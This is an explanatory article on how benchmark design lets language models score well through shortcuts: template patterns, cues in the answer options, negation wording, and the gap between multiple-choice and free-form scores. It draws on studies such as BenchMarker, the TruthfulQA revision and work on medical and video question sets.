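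| Model | Accuracy when "yes" is correct | Accuracy when "no" is correct | Average | Possible score by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67% | 87% | 77% | 55–57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 64% | 69% | 38–56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57% | 82% | 69% | 39–51% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 94% | 10% | 52% | 8–10% |

Qwen3 0.6B's average accuracy is close to that of random guessing, but its score by pair is well below the 25% that guessing would get, because it nearly always answers "yes". The stronger models also score much lower by pair than by average accuracy. Hasan and colleagues turned off the chain of thought or minimized reasoning where they could, so the table doesn't show the best these models can do.

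Paired scoring also depends on a clear negation. Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time when the negated question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Confusion alone is unlikely to push a score so far below 50%. As the team points out, an everyday question like "Is it not correct that she'll be there?" often invites the listener to agree. A model that reads the negated question this way will answer "yes" when the answer key says "no". Benchmark writers should therefore avoid this wording or score these questions separately.

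### How templates work

Hasan and colleagues generated their 14,320 prompts from 15 templates. A template is a sentence with slots for names, numbers or relations. A program fills in the slots and works out the correct answer, so nobody has to write an answer key by hand. The program can produce thousands of items, make them gradually harder, and replace them if models may have memorised them.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), an influential early use of templates in mathematics, turned school problems from GSM8K into templates with changeable names and numbers. It showed that models' scores could fall when only those details changed. Templates are thus a useful check on memorisation, but a model that can't memorise the questions may still learn the pattern that produces them.

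Consider a template that places people in a queue, gives the position of each neighbouring pair in random order, and asks about the two people at the ends:

> Leo is in front of Zoe. Zoe is in front of Sam. Mia is in front of Leo. Is Mia in front of Sam?

The intended solution links the sentences into the order Mia, Leo, Zoe, Sam. A much simpler rule also works, which is to find the sentence containing the first name in the question and answer "yes" if the name comes first in that sentence and "no" if it comes last. Mia comes first, so the answer is "yes". For "Is Sam in front of Mia?", the rule gives "no", which is also correct.

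The rule works however long the queue is, because a person at one end appears in only one sentence. It fails if the question is about Leo and Zoe, who each appear in two. Scoring a question and its negation as a pair guards against a preference for one answer, but it wouldn't reveal this shortcut, because a model using the shortcut could get both versions right by reversing its answer when the question began "Is it false that".

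*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses a test of this kind and acknowledges the shortcut. In each pair, the second question reworded some sentences of the first, for example from "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy", without changing the correct answer. With 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly, but it answered both versions correctly in only 56.8% of pairs. A correct answer to one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer another correctly. These errors don't show how many steps of reasoning the model can manage, because the shortcut makes long queues easier than they look.

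Narrow wording can also distort comparisons between models. GPT-4.1 averaged 93.1% across all queue lengths on the original questions about "in front of" and "behind", but 70.9% when Jiang and Zhai changed the relation to "left" and "right". It answered "yes" to 78% of the left/right questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. Qwen3.5-27B improved from 81.4% to 86.2% with the same change, so which of the two models ranked higher depended on the relation used.

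More reasoning removed most of the errors. For queues of up to 1,024 names, GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% and 82.6% on the two wordings without reasoning, and above 99% on both with high reasoning effort. In a separate test with 2,048 names, it scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on the reworded version.

### Shortcuts in tests of cause and effect

CLadder, a widely used test of causal reasoning, is an example of how a template can undermine a benchmark. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each question starts from a causal graph that shows which factors influence others. A program calculates a yes/no answer from the graph, and templates turn the problem into ordinary language. The model should have to identify the causal relationships and work out what would happen if somebody changed one factor.

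*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that many questions in CLadder don't require causal reasoning. One common type gives the probability of an outcome without a treatment and then with it, and asks whether the treatment would increase or decrease the chance of the outcome. In real data, a third factor can make this comparison misleading. If a drug goes mainly to the sickest patients, those who take it may do worse even though it helps. But in CLadder's questions, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" almost always gives the right answer.

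Four open language models at first scored between 52% and 64%, and all exceeded 80% after training on 2,000 CLadder questions and 94% after 16,000. The team had generated new questions for the experiments, so the models must have learned features of the generator and not just particular questions. The team also trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on surface features of the questions. It scored 87%, close to the language models' results.

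When Clarke and colleagues then removed the background and causal graph from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Comparing the two remaining probabilities is a sensible response to incomplete information, so this small drop is limited evidence of a shortcut. The models also scored 11 to 21 points above chance when the prompts lacked numbers needed for the calculation, which is harder to explain. In another experiment, removing "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on one question from 100% to about 0%.

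The team thinks the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies in their training data. The experiments show that this could happen, but not that it did, since the companies don't publish their training data. It is also puzzling that the leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, a similar test from another group, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% on it. CounterBench evidently has usable surface patterns too, so the language models' low scores aren't a clean measure of their causal reasoning.

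### Shortcuts in tests of beliefs about other people

Templates are also common in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) describes the classic test, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The correct answer is that Sally will look in the basket, because she doesn't know Anne moved the marble. Harder versions ask what one person thinks another person thinks.

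Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, asked a language model to suggest simple rules for solving eight such datasets, and then tested the rules on other questions. Four datasets had serious shortcuts:

| Dataset | Example of a rule | Accuracy of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Name the object's location when the outermost person in the chain of beliefs leaves | 95% |
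| ExploreToM | For questions about containers, name the last one mentioned | 87–91% |
| FANToM | If the question asks whether someone knows something, answer "yes" if their name is in the text | 86% where the rules apply |
| ToMi | If the question says "really" or "now", name the object's final location | 75% |

On Hi-ToM, the rule reached 99% on the questions with three or four levels of belief, which should have been the hardest. A high score on these questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can track several people's beliefs. Questions about intentions were less prone to shortcuts than questions about where people think an object is.

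Training on such questions can even make a model worse on other datasets. After Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM, its score on that dataset rose from 62.0% to about 95%, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to about 35%. Developers who looked only at the ExploreToM score would conclude that the training had worked.

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) proposes another check, in which separate software tracks the events in a story. If this removes most of a model's errors, the benchmark may mainly test reading and tracking events. The remaining errors are better evidence of difficulty reasoning about beliefs.

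### Making templates safer

Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the generator and its questions private so that models can't learn the patterns during training. If the questions are already public, researchers can train a simple classifier on them and report its score alongside the language models' scores. If the classifier scores 87%, a language model's score of 90% is weak evidence that it can reason. They also consider building a generator so realistic that the only patterns in its questions also hold in the real world, but think this is unlikely to succeed without data from real systems.

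Questions made from templates differ from ordinary problems, even when the questions are kept private. A template usually supplies exactly the facts that the model needs and states what it has to decide. Someone asking whether to recall a product may leave out important facts, include irrelevant ones or ask the wrong question. Working out what the problem is can be the hardest part, and a model answering a template question normally doesn't have to do it.

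## Can a model find the right option without reading the question?

An options-only test hides the question and asks the model to choose from the options alone. A score clearly above random guessing shows that the options contain information about the correct answer. It doesn't show what that information is, or whether models rely on it when they can read the question.

### Odd ones out and other cues

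*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an item whose options are a soda can (the correct answer), Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that isn't shown the question might choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three don't break down naturally, and choose the can for the reason the question writer intended. The answer is marked correct either way, though only the second route requires any knowledge of recycling.

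Length and format can also give an answer away. Chandak and colleagues found an MMLU-Pro biology question in which the correct option lists six parts of a cell, while the other nine list three each. In a chemistry question, nine options end in the unit J/K and the tenth, which is correct, is a plain 0. Someone who knew the habits of question writers could get both right without knowing any biology or chemistry.

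Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open language models options-only versions of ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which the model chooses how a passage continues. Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. Llama 2 70B scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above the baseline.

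The models might have memorised the answer keys. To check, the team showed them each question with the correct answer's text in all four positions, so that only a model that remembered the letter could beat the baseline. The models almost never did, so they probably hadn't memorised the letters, but they could still have remembered the wording of an answer.

The team also had three of the models judge each option on its own as true or false. A model that called *m* options true, including the correct one, earned 1/*m*, its chance of picking the correct one from them at random. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so comparing the options must have helped. On HellaSwag, two of the three scored higher when they judged the options separately, which suggests that many of its distractors look wrong by themselves.

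Finally, the models guessed the missing question and then answered the question they had guessed. This worked about as well as choosing an option directly. In 43 ARC cases, Llama chose correctly and had written a question that one of the options could answer. Its question meant the same as the original in 42% of these cases.

### A classifier trained on options alone

A model that sees a few examples may miss cues that a model could learn from thousands. Chandak and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict the correct option from the list of options alone. Before this training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with only the options. They trained it on each benchmark's own training questions, or on a random half of the test set if there were none, and measured its accuracy on held-out questions.

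The last column of the table uses the guessing formula to put benchmarks with different numbers of options on the same scale.

| Benchmark | Chance | Held-out accuracy | Share solved, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
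| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

The questions in MMMU-Pro are about images, and the classifier was given neither the image nor the question. Even DeBERTa, an older model with about an eighth as many parameters as Qwen, did about as well on MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA v2, though it learned nothing from the benchmarks with ten options.

A better classifier might find more cues, so these figures are a minimum for how much the options reveal. They don't measure how often models exploit the cues in ordinary use. The classifier was trained on many answers from the same benchmark, but a model being tested has had no such training unless its developer used similar questions. Some of the signal may also come from factual knowledge, since a model can use the fact that spiders don't eat grass to reject an option that says they do, whatever the question was. Chandak and colleagues propose avoiding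 the problem by dropping the options and using answer matching.

### Why model-written distractors made the cues stronger

The classifier's accuracy rose from 39% on MMLU to 41% on MMLU-Pro, even though GPT-4-Turbo's extra distractors lowered chance from 25% to 10%. This is probably because the correct option still came from a human exam while most of the distractors came from a language model, and a classifier can learn to tell the two kinds of writing apart. If it could spot all six added distractors in an MMLU question, it would be left with the original four options, where the older cues give 39% accuracy. This rough estimate is close to the measured 41%, but MMLU-Pro also includes questions from other sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new distractors.

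*SUREON* (2026), a benchmark of surgical reasoning, identifies two ways this happens. The correct answers came from transcripts, while a language model wrote the first distractors from its general knowledge. These distractors were shorter and vaguer than the correct answers, with less clinical detail. They also shared the model's usual vocabulary and sentence patterns, which another model could learn during training. The team then had several models write new distractors using retrieved material, to match the correct answers in length, phrasing and detail.

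Even when one model writes the entire test, a classifier can still often find the correct option without the question. YourBench, a tool that generates tests from documents, produced a version of MMLU on which Chandak and colleagues' classifier reached 61%. The correct options may stand out because they have to agree with a document, whereas the model can invent the distractors freely.

According to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), HellaSwag's builders took human-written passages from existing data, including WikiHow articles, and added machine-generated alternative endings. Grammatical errors in those endings can make them easier to reject. The same team found that models could score up to 70% without seeing the passage, and released GoldenSwag, a filtered subset with fewer flawed questions. Prompted models found GoldenSwag harder to answer from the options alone, but the trained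 classifier scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on the original.

A filter may therefore remove the questions that one kind of model can answer without reading them, but leave patterns that another kind can learn. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal benchmarks, is named after this problem.

### TruthfulQA and its revision

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. It was designed for free-form answers, and many of its reference answers paraphrase one another so that graders could recognise different wordings. In the multiple-choice version, which has one correct option and four or five wrong ones, these paraphrases became cues that could help a model find the right option without reading the question.

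*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) describes two rules for choosing an answer to TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions without reading the question. The first is to eliminate any option that implies another option. If "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana" are both on the list, neither can be the only correct answer. The second is to pick the odd one out, such as "nothing happens" in a list of disasters. Using whichever rule leaves fewer options, and guessing among those, would in theory score 79.6% on a sample of 256 questions, compared with 22% for random guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro got about two thirds right when it applied the rules without seeing the questions.

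TruthfulQA's authors saw a draft of the critique and released a fix in January 2025, a day before the critique appeared. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) gave each question only two options, the correct answer and one that states the misconception. Where they could, they chose wrong answers similar in length and format to the correct ones.

Evans and colleagues also argued that models had probably not been using the old cues much. Scores on the two versions were closely correlated, and nearly every model did better on the new one. They reasoned that if the extra wrong options had been helping, capable models should have done better on the old version. But guessing is more successful with fewer options. A model that can answer 70% of the questions and guesses the rest would score 85% with two options and 76% with five, so the cues would have had to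 add more than nine points to make its score on the old version higher. The comparison is evidence against heavy use of the cues, but it could easily miss moderate use.

The revision removed the paraphrases but left other differences between true and false answers. Six months later, Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 83% on the revised version without seeing the questions.

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) showed that part of the remaining signal has nothing to do with facts. The study described each answer by six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length and how varied its vocabulary is. A simple statistical model using only these features correctly labelled 68.9% of the individual answers as true or false. When the number of negations was left out, its accuracy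 fell to 62.5%. The project page reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This cue comes partly from the subject, because "no" is often the right response to a question about a myth.

Namjoo and colleagues then repeatedly removed the pair of answers that most strengthened the pattern. With 476 of the 790 pairs left, the six features predicted only 52.2% of labels correctly, and the ranking of 14 open models correlated at 0.915 with their ranking on the full set. The procedure targets only those features, so a language model may still find other cues in the remaining pairs. The team applied the same check to 13 other benchmarks and found even stronger cues in two. In HaluEval QA, a test for detecting made-up answers, the made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3.

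### Do models use the cues when they can read the question?

A model that can answer from the options alone may still use the question when it has one. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but have opposite answers. A model that ignored the question and always preferred the same option would get exactly one of the two right. Balepur and Rudinger searched six commonsense datasets for pairs in which each question's correct answer was a wrong option for the other, and found 820 questions.

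They ranked 12 models on the original questions and on the pairs. Models that owed their high positions to cues in the options should have dropped in the second ranking. The order hardly changed, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the number of examples in the prompt. This is good evidence that the cues didn't decide the ranking, but the scores themselves could still be inflated, because cues that helped every model equally would raise all the scores without changing the order.

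### What reasoning traces reveal

A second reply to the critics is that answering from the options alone can take real reasoning. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) examined this by reading what models wrote before choosing an answer. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Every model answered with and without the question stem, and with and without reasoning.

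Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the full question, and in 15 when they saw only the options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC without seeing the questions, more than twice the chance level. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort made its reasoning traces much longer but improved its options-only accuracy only slightly, so longer reasoning doesn't seem to make models much better at guessing the answer from the options.

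One of the researchers then sorted the strategies in 180 options-only traces on ARC from three models. A second researcher checked 20 of them and agreed on 93% of the labels. The traces contained five strategies:

- recalling facts about an option
- eliminating options that are false
- noticing what several options have in common
- guessing the missing question
- using a shallow cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

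The first four strategies use skills that a science test might reasonably reward. Traces with shallow cues were more likely to end in a wrong answer on ARC, though no strategy predicted success or failure on MMLU. When a model guessed the question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%.

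These numbers would be weaker evidence of inference if the models had guessed an option first and then invented a question to fit it. A question invented to fit the correct option is far more likely to match the original than one invented to fit a distractor, so the same gap could appear without inference. The models could also have memorized the questions, although none of the reconstructions matched the original word for word.

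To check whether the traces were informative, the researchers had GPT-5 predict each model's choice from its trace, and it was right more than 90% of the time. They also altered the options in 42 questions, such as by duplicating the correct one or replacing it with a false statement, and the models always changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. These results show that the traces aren't arbitrary, but a trace can match a decision without causing it.

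When the same models had the full questions, their responses sometimes mentioned shallow cues too, but usually to check an answer they had already reached. That fits Balepur and Rudinger's finding that models don't depend on the cues when they have the question.

*From Small to Large* tested whether 12 models from 2024 to 2026 could reconstruct 2,576 medical questions from the answer options alone. Qwen 3.7 Plus's reconstructions matched the original question 26.8% of the time, and the weakest model's 9.3%. The model that judged the matches had accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases and rejected all 156 deliberate mismatches in a trial, so careless grading probably doesn't explain the result. But the study can't show whether the models inferred the questions or remembered them. When given the full question and options, the models were 7.4 percentage points more accurate on the questions they could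 reconstruct. Still, for every model, a majority of the questions (between 55.9% and 71.0%) were ones it answered correctly but couldn't reconstruct.

### BenchMarker's audit of current benchmarks

BenchMarker is a set of automated checks that tries to separate harmful shortcuts from this kind of inference. For each question, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet get only the options, reason step by step, choose one and guess the original question. A model judge compares the guessed question with the real one. BenchMarker flags a shortcut if the models' majority answer is correct but the guessed question doesn't match. In the soda can example, it would flag "the only drink" but not the reasoning about recycling.

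It also searches the web for an exact or nearly exact copy of each question, and checks the question against 19 rules that educators use, such as having a clear stem, plausible distractors and only one correct answer. The team compared the judges' decisions with 8,042 human judgements. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61 for shortcuts and 0.44 for copies online. For writing flaws, the best single model reached 0.53 on AI benchmarks and 0.33 on student exams. This agreement is moderate at best, so the results are more useful for comparing benchmarks than for rejecting individual questions.

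The team audited up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks, and then some revised versions:

| Benchmark | Found online | Shortcut | Average share of the 19 rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0% | 31% | 42% |
| GoldenSwag | 0% | 34% | 44% |
| MMLU | 45% | 12% | 12% |
| MMLU-Pro | 24% | 12% | 15% |
| MMLU-Redux | 44% | 13% | 12% |

Educators consider it unacceptable for a question to break two or more writing rules, and every HellaSwag question did. In seven of the 12 benchmarks, more than 90% of the questions did. Benchmarks based on student exams had fewer writing flaws than those written by crowdworkers or language models, but more of their questions were online, often on study sites.

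On TruthfulQA, the three models chose correctly from the options alone 83% of the time, but BenchMarker counted only 6% of the questions as having shortcuts. It doesn't count a correct choice as a shortcut if the model could guess the question from the options, and an option such as "No, water cannot be turned into wine" makes the question easy to guess. This rule can miss shortcuts, because a model that guesses the question may still choose the option for beginning with "No". It can also overcount them, because a lucky guess looks the same as a shortcut when the model has guessed the wrong question. The true share of questions with harmful cues could therefore be higher or lower than BenchMarker's estimate.

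Shortcuts affected the evaluation less than bad writing did. Removing the flagged shortcuts did not change the ranking of ten models. Averaged across the benchmarks, the models scored 75% on questions with two or more writing flaws and 84% on the rest. Removing the badly written questions moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first, and the ranking as a whole changed more than it did with random samples of the same size. Some wrong answers on these benchmarks may therefore reflect confusing questions more than weak reasoning.

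Repairing a benchmark can introduce new flaws. GoldenSwag cut the share of questions with more than one correct option from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between stem and options rose from 68% to 79%. The share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one MMLU-Pro question about how an element's atomic number changes, the keyed answer is "zero", but the model-written distractor "does not change" is also correct.

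Asking a model to fix the questions helped only partly. When GPT-5.2 rewrote TruthfulQA questions using a list of their flaws, the share with two or more flaws fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten questions had a new flaw.

A small change aimed at a particular cue can work better. One ARC question that Balepur and colleagues studied asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which releases heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the glass bottle.

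## What happens to scores when the options are taken away?

A researcher can measure how much the options help by asking a model the same questions with and without them. The difference between the two scores is the format gap. Part of the gap comes from lucky guesses, since a model that doesn't know an answer may still guess the right option but will rarely guess the right free-form answer.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, propose a measure that removes this luck. If A_MC is a model's accuracy with options, A_FT its accuracy on free-form answers and k the number of options, its "exploitation" is

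E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k

E is the amount by which the score with options exceeds what the guessing formula predicts for a model that knows a share A_FT of the answers. Suppose a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without them. Blind guessing would lift the 60% to 70%, which leaves

E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20

So 10 points of the 30-point gap are luck, and 20 need another explanation.

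"Exploitation" is a harsh name for E, which includes points a model earns by ruling out two options with real knowledge as well as points it earns from careless cues in the wording. E also rises when a grader rejects a correct free-form answer, or when a question makes no sense without its options. Because A_MC can't exceed 1, E can't exceed (1 − A_FT)(k − 1)/k. With four options, that limit is 0.30 for a model that scores 60% without options and 0.15 for one that scores 80%, so a strong model may have a low E simply because it has little left to gain.

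### Reasoning before or after the options appear

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA Diamond, school and competition mathematics, economics problems and questions about what a Python program prints. The models ranged from small open ones to OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that is now several generations old. The main formats differed in when, if ever, a model saw the options:

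| Format | What happens, in order |
|---|---|
| Options only | Options, chain of thought, letter |
| Ordinary multiple choice | Question and options, chain of thought, letter |
| Free-form | Question, chain of thought, written answer |
| Late options | Question, chain of thought, options, letter at once |
| Late options with more reasoning | Question, chain of thought, options, second chain of thought, letter |

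Many multiple-choice questions don't work as free-form questions. The team dropped questions that mention the options ("Which of the following...") or are unfinished sentences, which cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. For several of the benchmarks that began as free-form tests, the wrong options were incorrect answers that 60 open models had given. Software graded the free-form answers by checking for an exact match, an equal number or an equivalent formula. The comparison between formats covers only questions whose reference answers the software could handle.

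Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% when they could see the options from the start. According to Raman and colleagues, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher in ordinary multiple choice than in free-form, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. At least one model, o3, was an exception. It scored 77.3% without options, so it can't have gained more than 23 points. Nearly every model's multiple-choice score was also higher than its free-form score plus a bonus for blind guessing.

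A harmless explanation would be that a model makes a small slip, gets an answer that isn't on the list and picks the nearest option. The team saw this in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Strict grading may explain some of the other cases, since the software would reject a correct answer phrased in a way it wasn't built to recognize.

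The late-options format tests whether being able to reason about the options affects a model's score. The team ran it on non-reasoning models and on three Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched off before the options appear. A model got credit if either its free-form answer or its later pick was correct. In all but one case, models still did better on ordinary multiple choice, and by more than they could have gained from the options alone. They must therefore have benefited from considering the question and the options together, for example by substituting each option into an equation. The Qwen3 models gained more this way than any non-reasoning model.

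Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice remains a good proxy for free-form performance if models finish reasoning before they see the options. This is hard to arrange for most reasoning models, which start reasoning again when the options appear. When allowed a second chain of thought, reasoning models scored even higher than in ordinary multiple choice, though they also had two chances to earn credit.

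### "None of the above" and harder distractors

If a model works backwards from the options, removing the correct one should lower its score. The team replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct", which works like "none of the above" but still makes sense when the options are shuffled. On a four-option test, the new option replaced the correct one in a quarter of the questions and a random distractor in the rest, so it was correct as often as a randomly chosen option would be.

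In the options-only format, this cut the reasoning models' lead over the other models from 12.6 points to 5.3. The new option was correct 25% of the time, but the reasoning models chose it 56% of the time and the other models 30%. In their chains of thought, the reasoning models often treated the missing question as a trick.

The models used the new option more sensibly when they were given the question. In a test where reasoning models answered freely before seeing the options, replacing an option with "No other option is correct" lowered most models' accuracy by 2 to 15 points. When a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose that option, it was right 85% of the time. But when the correct answer was missing, it chose the option only 58% of the time and otherwise picked a distractor. A model that had reliably worked out the answer before seeing the options would have rejected the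 distractors.

Replacing the correct option with "No other option is correct" can also reward a wrong answer. If a model calculates 17 when the correct answer is 19, and 17 isn't listed, it will choose the replacement option and be marked correct without having solved the problem. A score on these questions therefore can't substitute for a free-form score.

Making the distractors harder didn't reliably help either. The team compared options-only accuracy on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing. Most models scored lower on MMLU-Pro, but non-reasoning models still typically scored between 5% and 10%, and two Mistral models scored higher than they had on MMLU. Reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than non-reasoning models did on MMLU.

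### A 31-point fall on medical exams

*From Small to Large* measured the format gap on newer models, using the 2,576 four-option medical questions from its reconstruction test. It tested fourteen models, and its averages cover the twelve main ones. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each free-form answer with the text of the correct option. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them, and every model lost at least 23 points.

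Blind guessing explains less than half of this. A model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed the rest would score

50.9% + 49.1%/4 = 63.2%

That leaves 19 points. The table gives the same calculation for eight of the models, along with the average number of tokens per question, prompt and reply combined.

| Model | With options | Without options | Gap left after guessing | Tokens with options | Tokens without |
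|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 15.4 points | 1,616 | 489 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 19.1 points | 2,620 | 1,953 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 24.7 points | 1,616 | 179 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 17.1 points | 1,681 | 400 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 23.4 points | 5,731 | 532 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 24.7 points | 1,808 | 206 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 15.0 points | 1,892 | 905 |
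| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 15.2 points | 1,687 | 392 |

Elimination probably explains part of the gap. A model that can't name a disease may still know enough to reject some of the options. If it could narrow every question it had missed to two options and guess between them, it would get about half of them right and score about 75%. That is still seven points short of 82.3%, so either elimination is more effective than this or something else also raises the score.

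Scores likely drop in part because models can recognize answers they can't produce. People often recognize a name they couldn't recall, and models seem to do something similar. In *LongAudioSpan*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked models about recordings that lasted from ten minutes to more than two hours. On questions about when something happened, the leading models' accuracy fell by about half when the options were removed. The team attributes this to models recognizing the right time in a list of four when they couldn't have produced it themselves.

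Some medical questions are also too vague to answer without their options. For example, one question in MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions, asks only for "the true statement" about a particular baby tooth, and many statements would be correct. *From Small to Large* doesn't describe removing such questions, whereas Raman and colleagues' filter removed 41% of MMLU-Pro. Without the options, average accuracy fell by 35.6 points on MedMCQA, compared with 28.7 on the US licensing exam questions. MedMCQA is also the harder set, so guessing accounts for some of that difference. After the correction for guessing, the drops are 20.8 and 18.5 points.

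Grading against a single reference answer can also lower the free-form score. A doctor might reasonably order either of two tests next, but the answer key lists only one, so the other can be marked wrong. The judge seems to have applied the answer keys well, since an independent reviewer agreed with all 25 rejections in a sample. However, a sample this small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 11%, which would lower the score by about five points. The reviewer was a veterinarian and mainly checked whether the judge had compared the answers correctly, not whether other answers would also have been good medicine.

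Scores may also have fallen because the models reasoned less without options. Average token use fell by about two thirds, from roughly 2,200 per question to 700. It fell by around 90% for Qwen 3.5 9B and the two MedGemma models, which Google trained for medicine, far more than for the others. These three also had the largest score gaps left after accounting for guessing, at 23 to 25 points, compared with 15 to 20 for the other nine models. A shorter chain of thought would explain this pattern just as well as the study's suggestion that medically trained models depend more on the options. The token counts are only a rough guide because they include the prompts, and the counts with options also cover 500 questions from another benchmark.

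So some of the 19 points reflect medical knowledge that a model has but can't recall unprompted, and some come from how the study asked and graded the questions. The study's data don't show how large each part is.

### Tracing the gap in video questions

An experiment on video comes closer to separating the causes. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, studied agents, systems that search a video in several steps before answering. They recorded an agent as it searched and answered without options, then went back to its last step and had it choose from the options using only the evidence it had already collected. They also had another model, which did not see the video, match the free-form answer to the closest option.

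The table shows results for one agent, Gaia, on three benchmarks. Two model judges scored the free-form answers from 0 to 100, and the team counted scores of 80 or more as correct.

| Method | EgoSchema | LVBench | Perception Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form, Claude as judge | 18.2% | 58.7% | 64.1% |
| Free-form, GPT as judge | 24.2% | 53.3% | 70.9% |
| Free-form answer matched to an option | 72.8% | 67.8% | 73.6% |
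| Options revealed at the last step | 80.8% | 79.2% | 78.9% |
| Options from the start | 81.0% | 82.3% | 80.6% |

On EgoSchema, the same free-form answers scored about 20% when judges compared them with the correct answer and 73% when a model matched them to an option. Most of the agent's answers must have contained enough to suggest the right option but not enough to be judged correct. Some of the matches will have been lucky, but random matching among five options would add only about 16 points. Matching made much less difference on Perception Test, so even the main cause of the format gap can vary between benchmarks.

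Across three agents and six benchmarks, revealing the options at the last step always gave a score within 3.4 points of ordinary multiple choice. The options therefore helped mainly when the agent had to answer, and did little to improve its search for evidence. Piercy and colleagues recommend revealing the options last because it keeps the search independent of them. This is a good way to check the search, but it doesn't bring the score any closer to a free-form score, since the agent can still reason about the options at the end. For the same reason, Raman and colleagues' advice to put the reasoning first works only if the model then chooses a letter without further thought.

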